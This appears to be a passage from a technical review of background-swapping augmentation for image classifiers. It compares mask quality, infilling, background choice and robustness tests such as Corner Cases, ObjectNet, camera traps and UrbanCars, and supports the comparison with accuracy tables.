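A mask that is too large includes a strip of the old background, while one that is too small cuts off part of the object. To compare the two errors, Nauen and colleagues expanded and shrank their masks by fixed percentages and trained only on the resulting pasted images. They used TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and 500 training images in each. Accuracy stayed about the same with larger masks but fell quickly as the masks shrank.

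Roder and Schweighofer found the same asymmetry on Waterbirds. They used the exact outlines that come with the dataset to relabel the grid squares that train AutoBackSwap's detector. They first marked a square as "bird" if at least a quarter of its pixels showed the bird, to match their human annotator's choices. Switching to a biased rule that marked every square with at least one bird pixel lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, but marking only squares completely filled by the bird lowered it sharply and also reduced average accuracy.

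A mask that is too small probably does more harm than one that is too large. If a bird fills 20% of the picture, expanding its mask by a fifth brings along old scenery worth 4% of the picture. The other 76% is still new, the whole bird is visible, and the label remains correct. Shrinking the mask by a fifth removes part of the bird, starting with thin parts such as bills and legs, which often identify the species. If the same undersized mask is used to clear the background, the missing parts also stay in the old scene and later appear alongside another bird.

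Mask size has a limit. Ryali and colleagues deliberately damaged the masks in their self-supervised training with MoCo-v2. The table shows how many points of ImageNet accuracy the background changes still added.

| Mask | Grey backgrounds (BG_RM) | Random backgrounds and matched negatives (BG_Swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Mirrored half the time | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Rotated by up to 25 degrees | +0.7 | +1.3 |
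| Shifted by up to 25% of the object's width and height | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Replaced by the bounding box | +0.1 | +1.0 |

Using a bounding box to separate the object from its background halved the gain from BG_Swaps and removed nearly all of the gain from BG_RM, even though the box contains the whole object. This is probably because both views then keep some of the same background around the object, such as the grass around a dog, and the network can again use it to match them. That leftover background is less useful to a classifier trained with labels.

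Ordinary imperfections in the masks matter far less. When Ryali and colleagues replaced masks from their annotation-free detector with masks from one trained on human annotations, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for any of their three training methods. On Spurious Vehicles, AutoBackSwap gained 2.9 points from exact masks, not much more than the variation between runs.

On Waterbirds, very coarse masks, on grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 squares, substantially lowered worst-group accuracy, however many images Roder and Schweighofer labelled. Grids finer than 16 by 16 helped a little, but only with enough labelled images to train the detector. Setting the detector's two thresholds by an automatic rule instead of by eye made almost no difference.

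The mask also has to cover the labelled object. ForAug finds objects by giving a segmentation model the class name, and some names are obscure. Adding a broader category to the prompt, so that the one for "sorrel" also mentions a horse, raised TinyImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points for ViT-Ti and 1.7 points for ViT-S. The masks covered at least part of the labelled object in 98.2% of pictures with only one, but only 66.8% of the objects in pictures with four. Objects that the mask misses remain in the background, although ForAug's filter favours masks that leave little evidence of the class behind.

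### Why removing the old object matters more than how the hole looks

Infilling raised ForAug's accuracy from 43.0% to 68.7%. In AutoBackSwap, a trained infilling model beat much simpler fills by only about 2 points of worst-group accuracy and 1 point of average accuracy. The two results are compatible because the first compares infilling with no infilling, while the second compares ways of filling.

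Before infilling, ForAug's backgrounds were complete photographs that still contained their own objects. An image of a dog pasted beside a truck was labelled "dog", so the network was penalised for recognising the truck. Changing the label didn't solve this. Nauen and colleagues got 31.6% with the pasted object's label, 31.3% with the background object's label, and 32.0% with a mixture of the two.

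Leaving the old object in the picture may also have trained the classifier to rely on cut edges. If a picture shows a dog and a truck and the label always belongs to the pasted one, cut edges are a good clue to which object to name, but they don't help on ordinary photographs, where nothing has been pasted. Nauen and colleagues did not test this, but it could help explain why accuracy was so low.

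Roder and Schweighofer removed the old bird in every version and varied only what went in its place. Besides the trained model, they tried scrambled patches of the remaining background, scrambled pixels, the picture's average colour, a constant grey, and noise. The scrambled fills and the average colour did about equally well, while grey and noise did worst. This makes some sense, since a fill taken from the picture at least has roughly the right colours for a lake or a forest.

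A comparison of two trained infilling models on TinyImageNet also suggests that the look of the infilled background matters little. Replacing LaMa with the much slower Attentive Eraser raised ViT-Ti's accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered ViT-S's by 0.5, both within the variation between runs. Discarding backgrounds that consisted mostly of infilling did not help much either, even though these tend to turn into repetitive texture. ViT-S reached 73.0% accuracy when Nauen and colleagues dropped only the completely infilled backgrounds and 72.8% when they dropped all those more than 60% infilled.

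A plain fill is probably good enough for a first attempt, provided the old object is completely removed. But the evidence for the simplest fills, average colour and scrambled pixels, comes only from Waterbirds, which has two classes and fairly uniform scenery. None of these studies tested them on all of ImageNet.

### Which background to use

ForAug can return an object to its own infilled background, or place it on a background from the same class or from any class. It also moves and resizes the object in all three cases. Nauen and colleagues compared the three options on TinyImageNet, with unedited photographs mixed in.

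| Training images | ViT-Ti | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| Own background | 67.2% | 69.9% |
| Background from the same class | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| Background from any class | 70.1% | 77.5% |

Drawing backgrounds from all classes worked best, although it produces the least plausible pictures. Its advantage over same-class backgrounds is negligible for ViT-Ti. For ViT-S, it is 2.0 points on TinyImageNet and 0.7 points on the full ImageNet (81.4% accuracy versus 80.7%).

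The same-class row accounts for 5.6 of the 9.2 points ViT-S gained, even though a background from the same class still predicts the label. Much of ForAug's gain on ordinary photographs therefore seems to come from showing each object against more backgrounds, not from breaking the link between background and label. Breaking that link should matter more on pictures with misleading backgrounds, which this comparison doesn't include.

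How backgrounds are chosen matters less in AutoBackSwap, where none of the sampling rules depends on which bird will be pasted. With the rare groups in the training set, worst-group accuracy was 93.8% when Roder and Schweighofer drew backgrounds by scenery type, 93.0% by class label and 93.1% from the whole pool. Labelling the scenery in every picture therefore raised worst-group accuracy by less than one percentage point.

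The pasted object's position and size had small effects once the backgrounds were clean. On TinyImageNet, ViT-S scored 72.3% on ordinary test images when Nauen and colleagues placed objects uniformly across the picture, against 71.3% to 71.5% when they favoured the centre or the borders. Drawing the object's size from a wider range added about 1 point. The same change added 11.4 points in the crude version of ForAug, perhaps because a large pasted object sometimes covered the original.

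### Keeping unedited photographs

On ImageNet, ViT-S scored 68.7% when trained only on recombined images, 10.4 points lower than with no pasting. Pasting lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' networks by a similar amount on ImageNet-9. Mixing in unedited photographs raised ViT-S's accuracy to 81.2%, about 2 points higher than with no pasting.

The timing of the unedited photographs matters as well as their number. Nauen and colleagues compared several schedules on TinyImageNet, using same-class backgrounds.

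| Share of unedited photographs | ViT-Ti | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| 20% throughout | 69.8% | 75.0% |
| 50% throughout | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Rising at a steady rate | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| Falling at a steady rate | 67.6% | 73.2% |
| Rising along a cosine curve | 71.3% | 75.7% |

A falling share of unedited photographs was hardly better than none, although it should include about as many of them over the course of training as a rising share does. The network seems able to learn from strange combinations of object and background early in training, but it needs to finish on pictures like those it will later classify.

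Even without mixing, both networks did better on TinyImageNet than with ordinary training, which is the opposite of the ImageNet result. TinyImageNet has less than a tenth as many training images, so extra variety probably helps more there.

Ryali and colleagues also found that swapping backgrounds too often hurts accuracy. With MoCo-v2, giving each view a random background with probability 0.2 raised accuracy from 67.7% to 69.2%, but at 0.4 the gain almost disappeared. SwAV was more sensitive, scoring 73.7% at 0.2 but only 67.2% at 0.3, 5 points below its score with no swaps. Enlarging the last part of the network and introducing the swaps gradually prevented this drop, so the best swap probability depends partly on how hard the training task already is.

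In the supervised experiments, a ResNet-50 scored 76.4% when trained with no swaps and 76.0% when trained with random backgrounds in half of the images. Further training on unedited photographs brought the swap-trained model back to 76.4%. This is consistent with an advantage from finishing on unedited photographs, though the same further training recovered only 0.1 points after training with grey backgrounds.

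### Edges and placement, and why object detectors differ

There is little reason to think that softening the edges of pasted objects helps a classifier. It raised ForAug's ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points, no more than the variation between runs. On TinyImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for ViT-Ti and 0.2 for ViT-S.

The edges of the pasted objects did matter in *Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017), a study of instance detection. An instance detector has to find one particular object, such as a certain brand of cereal, and draw a box around it. Dwibedi and colleagues pasted cut-out objects at random positions in photographs of indoor scenes, trained a detector on the results and tested it on real kitchens. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms.

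With no blending, the detector scored 65.9. Blurring the edges raised this to 68.9, but Poisson blending, which smooths the join and alters the lighting, lowered it to 58.4. Mixing blending styles gave 72.4, and rendering each scene several times with different styles gave 73.7. Variety worked better than any single style. If the same cup appears in the same place with three kinds of edge, the detector can't rely on one kind to find it.

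Dwibedi and colleagues then pasted in other objects that the detector was supposed to ignore, which raised the score to 76.2. The extra objects made the images more cluttered and meant that a cut edge no longer always belonged to a target.

The difference between the tasks explains much of the contrast with ForAug. A detector has to locate the object, and a cut edge shows where it is. Cut edges don't help a classifier choose between "dog" and "truck" in ForAug's recombined images, because every class has them. They could still mislead a classifier if they differed between classes, for instance because masks of furry animals were rougher than masks of cars.

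Random placement worked for Dwibedi and colleagues but failed for Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets* (2018). Their detectors had to find any member of a category, such as any boat, after training on only 1,464 photographs. Separate detectors for 20 categories scored an average of 58.0 without pasting and 56.9 with objects pasted at random. No style of blending made random placement better than no pasting.

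Dvornik and colleagues then trained another network to predict what belonged inside a blanked-out box from its surroundings. For each picture they tried 200 boxes and pasted objects only where this network gave a category a score above 0.8. With this guidance, the average rose to 62.0.

Dvornik and colleagues ran two more tests on five categories to separate the effect of placement from that of ragged edges. Ordinary training averaged 48.7 on these categories. Moving every training object of the category into a random scene lowered the score to 33.9. Enlarging each object slightly and pasting it back where it had been raised the score to 51.6, despite the visible seams, so the drop in the first test came from the unfamiliar surroundings.

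Dvornik and colleagues suggest that an instance detector can focus on one specific object's appearance, whereas a category detector has to learn how varied objects relate to varied scenes. The category detector also has to classify many parts of each picture, most of which contain nothing of interest, so learning where boats usually appear helps it avoid false alarms. Random placement lowered the score for boats from 47.8 to 41.9 but raised the score for birds from 48.8 to 55.1, perhaps because the birds in these photographs already appeared in many settings.

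Plausible placement helped less when there was more training data. A single detector trained on all 20 categories, with about 20 times as many labelled objects, gained only 1.3 points from it. The test photographs were also ordinary ones, in which boats are mostly on water. Dvornik and colleagues did not check whether random placement made their detectors better at finding objects in unusual settings, such as a boat on a trailer.

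## Do the gains hold on photographs that nobody edited?

A classifier trained on pasted images may do well on pasted tests partly because it has learned to cope with cut edges and filled holes. This could affect the results for ForAug, which recombines objects and backgrounds across ImageNet. Nauen and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on backgrounds from all classes by its accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class, so a network that ignores backgrounds would score 1. The small transformer ViT-S scored 0.73 after ordinary training and 0.99 after training with ForAug. They take this to mean that the network classifies by the foreground alone, but the same program made both the training and test images.

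Unedited photographs have no paste marks, so a classifier's familiarity with those marks can't help it. But unedited photographs also make it harder to isolate the effect of the background. Nobody can photograph the same animal in the same pose and light in two habitats, so other things always change along with the background.

### A test pasted in a different way

Nauen and colleagues also used a test set called Corner Cases. Its images are pasted too, so it doesn't remove the doubt, but the method of pasting is different. ForAug cuts objects out along their outlines and softens the edges, while Corner Cases pastes the whole bounding box, which includes some of the original background. Its objects are 56, 84 or 112 pixels in size, in an image 224 pixels wide, and appear in the centre or a corner, on their own infilled background or a random one.

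The table shows accuracy without and with ForAug. ViT-B is a larger version of ViT-S. The last two columns are for centred objects of the middle size.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Corner Cases, own background | Corner Cases, random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.1% → 81.4% | 56.8% → 66.3% | 31.3% → 47.7% |
| ViT-B | 77.6% → 81.1% | 51.5% → 65.3% | 27.3% → 47.6% |
| DeiT-S | 80.1% → 80.0% | 62.8% → 62.1% | 37.1% → 41.6% |
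| Swin-S | 79.4% → 80.6% | 59.2% → 64.4% | 39.1% → 43.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3% → 78.8% | 65.8% → 68.5% | 44.4% → 48.5% |

ForAug improved every network's accuracy on random backgrounds, but none stopped relying on the background entirely. The ratio of random-background accuracy to own-background accuracy for ViT-S rose from 0.55 without ForAug to 0.72 with it, far below the 0.99 on ForAug's own test. The results of the two tests aren't strictly comparable, because a rectangle of old scenery blends into its own background but stands out against a random one. Some of the remaining loss may therefore have little to do with the new scene. Still, the claim "classifies by the foreground alone" looks too strong.

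For Swin-S, a transformer of a different design, the difference between the two backgrounds didn't shrink (20.1 points without ForAug, 20.6 with it). Swin-S's gain on random backgrounds seems to come from recognising small objects better in general.

DeiT-S, which has the same design as ViT-S but is trained with a heavier mix of standard augmentations, shows the opposite pattern. With ForAug, its accuracy barely changed on ordinary photographs, fell slightly on objects shown against their own backgrounds, and rose by more than 4 points on objects shown against random backgrounds. General improvement can't explain that rise, but training on objects pasted onto other scenes still could.

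### ForAug on real photographs

The ImageNet column in the table partly answers this question, because its test photographs are unedited. The gains there depend on the training recipe ForAug is added to. ViT-B gained 6.0 points with a basic recipe and nothing with the heaviest one, which had already brought it to 81.9%. Nauen and colleagues suggest that strong augmentation uses a smaller network's full capacity. The largest transformer, ViT-L, gained 4.5 points, but from a baseline of only 75.3%, below that of the much smaller ViT-S, so some of ForAug's benefit probably comes from preventing overfitting in large networks.

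ForAug also helped when Nauen and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on other photo collections without any pasting. ViT-B's accuracy at telling aircraft models apart rose from 71.7% to 79.0%. Backgrounds can't help much with that task, since most kinds of aircraft appear against the same runways and skies, so the network had presumably learned more about objects. ResNet-50 gained 2.1 points on aircraft but nothing on pet breeds.

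None of these tests deliberately changes the background. ImageNet-A is a harder test, made of real photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. ForAug raised ViT-B's accuracy on it by 16.0 points, and the largest gain for any network was about 19 points. DeiT-S was again the exception, and its accuracy dropped slightly.

Much of the 19-point gain on ImageNet-A seems to come from better training overall rather than from ignoring backgrounds. DeiT-S became less sensitive to random backgrounds on Corner Cases but did not improve on ImageNet-A. ViT-B, which did improve there, had also improved on ordinary photographs. The evidence is thin, because DeiT-S is only one network.

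It is also uncertain how much backgrounds contribute to the errors on ImageNet-A. The set was defined by the mistakes of a particular ResNet-50, so that network starts from 0% and its accuracy cannot fall when the pictures are changed. When Ryali and colleagues removed the backgrounds, its accuracy rose by 2.8 points, which they took as a sign that misleading backgrounds account for some of the difficulty. But a freshly trained ResNet-50 scores about 2.2% on the unedited photographs, nearly as much as the original network scored without backgrounds. Self-supervised networks did worse when the backgrounds were removed.

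### Animals in unusual settings

Qizhou Wang and colleagues released CounterAnimal in 2024, using photographs of 45 ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people post pictures of wildlife. According to *SwordBench* (2026), they removed poor and ambiguous pictures by hand and divided the rest into those showing animals in common settings and those showing them in uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) contrasts these natural images with Waterbirds, where both the birds and the scenery are cut-outs.

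Nauen and colleagues found that ForAug narrowed the accuracy gap between common and uncommon settings. This is the most direct evidence that training on recombined images reduces reliance on backgrounds in real photographs.

But the gap also reflects differences other than background. According to *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), the creators first measured CLIP's accuracy on the photographs, then identified the kinds of background in those where its accuracy was low. "Uncommon" therefore partly means "hard for CLIP". Many animals in the uncommon group are so well camouflaged that people struggle to find them, while the common group includes animals on plain white. Some pictures are duplicates, and some show no visible animal.

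A network could narrow the gap just by getting better at finding camouflaged animals. Training with ForAug might well improve this skill, since it shows objects at many sizes and positions. Measuring the effect of backgrounds alone would require comparing animals that are equally easy to see in both settings.

Zaazou and Thomas partly address this with pairs of similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. They chose some pairs because the two animals share camouflage. In the final classifier's training photographs, each animal appears in only one kind of setting. The test photographs also show each animal in the other's setting, so a classifier that has learned the setting instead of the animal gets those wrong. Both sets of photographs are unedited, although the underlying network has already trained on synthetic scenes.

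### ObjectNet and a fairer comparison

Ryali and colleagues tested their self-supervised networks on ObjectNet, which varies the backgrounds of its objects in a controlled way but also varies their orientation and the camera's viewpoint. They also used ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes. BG_Random uses random backgrounds only, and BG_Swaps combines them with a matched negative. A pass is one run through the training photographs.

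| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2, 220 passes | 67.7% | 54.7% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| MoCo-v2 + BG_Swaps, 220 passes | 69.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| MoCo-v2, 800 passes | 71.0% | 58.9% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| MoCo-v2 + BG_Swaps, 800 passes | 72.2% | 60.3% | 20.8% | 5.3% |
| BYOL, 1,000 passes | 73.8% | 61.9% | 20.8% | 5.3% |
| BYOL + BG_Random, 300 passes | 73.9% | 62.1% | 22.3% | 6.1% |

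With BG_Swaps, MoCo-v2 gained 3.8 points on ObjectNet, about twice its gain on ImageNet. But it had far more room to improve on ObjectNet, where it gets most pictures wrong. The swaps removed a smaller share of its errors on ObjectNet (4.4%) than on ImageNet (5.6%).

Longer training is a better comparison because it improves a network without specifically targeting backgrounds. Increasing training from 220 to 800 passes raised MoCo-v2's accuracy by 3.3 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on ObjectNet, while background swaps raised it by 1.8 points on ImageNet and 3.8 on ObjectNet. The network trained for 220 passes with swaps beats the one trained for 800 passes without them on ObjectNet, but loses to it on the other three sets.

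The two BYOL rows give a clearer comparison because the networks are practically equal on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The one trained with random backgrounds is 1.5 points better on ObjectNet and 0.8 points better on ImageNet-A. The swaps therefore help specifically with unusual pictures, and paste marks can't be the reason because these photographs weren't edited.

Reduced reliance on backgrounds may not explain the gains, however. Ryali and colleagues also found that changing backgrounds made their networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which could help them recognise objects seen from odd angles. The new backgrounds don't have to be real ones, either. With SwAV, plain grey backgrounds raised ObjectNet accuracy from 16.1% to 19.3%, compared with 18.1% for random backgrounds.

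ImageNet-V2 provides the least evidence about backgrounds, because its images were not chosen for unusual ones. The 2.5-point gain with MoCo-v2 mainly rules out the possibility that the swaps helped only because of some peculiarity of the original test set.

### New places for camera traps

The least encouraging result comes from camera traps, where biologists want an existing classifier to work when they put a camera somewhere new. Chang and colleagues used the photographs from the American Southwest that Beery and colleagues had used to show that accuracy drops at new locations. The photographs cover 15 classes of animal. Chang's team trained on 13,553 of them and tested on 15,827 from familiar locations and 23,275 from new ones.

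Some animals appear much more often than others, and the mix differs between the two test sets. Chang and colleagues therefore measured AUC, which scores how well a classifier ranks pictures that belong to each class above pictures that don't. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Training | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.1 | 70.2 |
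| + random backgrounds | 82.7 | 70.8 |
| + factual, Shuffle | 84.2 | 70.8 |
| + counterfactual, Tile | 86.2 | 70.4 |
| + factual Shuffle and counterfactual Tile | 85.0 | 72.3 |
| Originals, with a penalty on outside pixels | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| + counterfactual Tile, with the penalty | 86.9 | 74.0 |

Random backgrounds added 0.6 points at new locations, less than the variation between runs. Combining factual and counterfactual images added 2.1 points, about the size of that variation. The same kind of combination had added 13.5 points of accuracy on Waterbirds with flipped backgrounds.

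The best method, counterfactual Tile with the penalty, improved the classifier by 3.8 points at new locations and 4.8 points at familiar ones. The gap between new and familiar locations therefore grew from 11.9 points to 12.9.

There are a few likely reasons. Swapping only recombines scenery from the training locations, so the scenery at a new location is as unfamiliar as before. A new location also brings different lighting and camera positions, which no swap in this experiment imitated. Beery and colleagues had found that cropping the pictures to the animals, which removes most of the background, still left more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. Replacing the background is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

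Chang and colleagues found that counterfactual images helped mainly at familiar locations. They suggest that misleading patterns exist even there, because the light changes and objects block the view. They also point to how small the animals are in the frame.

### When the background isn't the only shortcut

A classifier that can no longer use the grass may start relying on something else that predicts the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), argue that this usually happens. To test it, they built UrbanCars, a set of pasted images with two shortcuts instead of one. Each picture shows a car in the middle, a scene behind it and another object to its right. Urban cars, such as sedans, usually appear in a city scene and beside an object such as a fire hydrant. Country cars, such as trucks, usually appear on a rural road and beside an animal such as a cow.

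The scene and the extra object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pictures, and neither matches in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The table shows each network's accuracy on test pictures with these same proportions, and how many points it loses on the unusual ones.

| Training | Usual mix | Unusual scene | Unusual object | Both unusual |
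|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 lost | 11.2 lost | 69.2 lost |
| Mixup | 98.3% | 12.6 lost | 9.3 lost | 61.8 lost |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 lost | 4.8 lost | 86.5 lost |
| Factual and counterfactual images | 96.8% | 16.0 lost | 0.4 gained | 19.4 lost |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 lost | 2.7 lost | 5.9 lost |

Li and colleagues count the method of Chang and colleagues among those that amplify a shortcut, because the drop in accuracy on unusual scenes grew from 15.3 to 16.0 points. A difference of 0.7 points, reported without any spread between runs, is weak evidence of amplification. On pictures where both cues mislead, accuracy rose from about 28% to about 77%. The method altered everything outside the car, including the hydrant, so it makes sense that it weakened the second shortcut, but it is odd that it did so little to reduce reliance on the scene.

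CutMix illustrates their thesis much better, because it reduced reliance on the extra object but tripled the loss on unusual scenes. This also fits the earlier suspicion about Waterbirds, where Roder and Schweighofer had tested CutMix only together with Mixup and colour changes. Mixup alone did no harm here.

The shift is also large for group-reweighting methods that are given labels for only one shortcut. When Li and colleagues trained Group DRO with labels for the scene alone, the loss on unusual scenes fell from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss on unusual objects rose from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the extra object alone, the loss on unusual objects fell and the loss on unusual scenes rose. A background swap has an advantage here because it removes an extra object, such as a cow, along with the field, and nobody has to identify the object as a shortcut first.

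Swapping backgrounds can't remove a shortcut that lies on the object. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and networks have learned to associate it with cartons. A mask that keeps the carton also keeps the watermark. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every ImageNet test picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 30 points. After they retrained its last layer with altered backgrounds, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 36 points, even though the BG-Gap on ImageNet-9, a measure of reliance on backgrounds, fell from 5.19 to 4.67.

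They present this as one shortcut growing while another shrinks. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the 6 points amount to three pictures of cartons. Over all 1,000 classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points before the retraining and 25.0 points after it. The retrained network also lost slightly less accuracy than before on pictures with altered textures. The evidence of a shift to other shortcuts is therefore weak for background changes on ImageNet.

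Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, all on top of the same features. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a test picture most resembles, and the program weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, where they swapped the scene and the extra object, both accuracy losses nearly vanished. On ImageNet, the BG-Gap fell to 3.82 points and the rise on cartons fell to 10, with ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The method requires knowing the shortcuts in advance, including the watermark, which had to be discovered before the method could address it.

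### Why heat maps don't settle it

Because every set of real photographs changes several things at once, another option is to examine the network itself with a heat map, which marks how strongly each pixel influences the answer. A map centred on the bird suggests, but doesn't prove, that the classifier has stopped using the lake.

Chang and colleagues checked whether such maps predict accuracy. They scored each network's maps by how well the influential pixels matched the object, then compared these scores with accuracy across all the networks they had trained. In a straight-line fit, the scores accounted for 40% of the differences in accuracy on Mixed-Next (R² = 0.4), 16% at new camera-trap locations and 8% on Waterbirds with flipped backgrounds.

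On Waterbirds images with flipped backgrounds, heavily penalizing the use of pixels outside the bird gave the best-matching maps of the methods compared, with a score of 57.7 against 48.8 for standard training. However, its accuracy was 72.4%, below the 76.1% of standard training. Training on counterfactual images from a generative model raised accuracy to 85.6%, though the match score was only 48.4. A network can rely mostly on the bird's pixels and still use an unreliable feature of the bird, and a small influence from the background may be enough to change a close decision.

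Different kinds of heat map can also give opposite results for the same network. Nauen and colleagues divided the object's share of the total influence by its share of the picture's area. An object that fills 20% of the picture and has 40% of the influence scores 2, and a score of 1 means no preference for the object. For the small transformer Swin-Ti, training with ForAug lowered this score from 0.9 to 0.7 when measured with Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, but raised it from 2.5 to 4.8 when measured with another method, integrated gradients. Nauen and colleagues suspect that Swin's implementation interferes with Grad-CAM, but anyone who had used only Grad-CAM would have concluded that ForAug made the network rely more on backgrounds.
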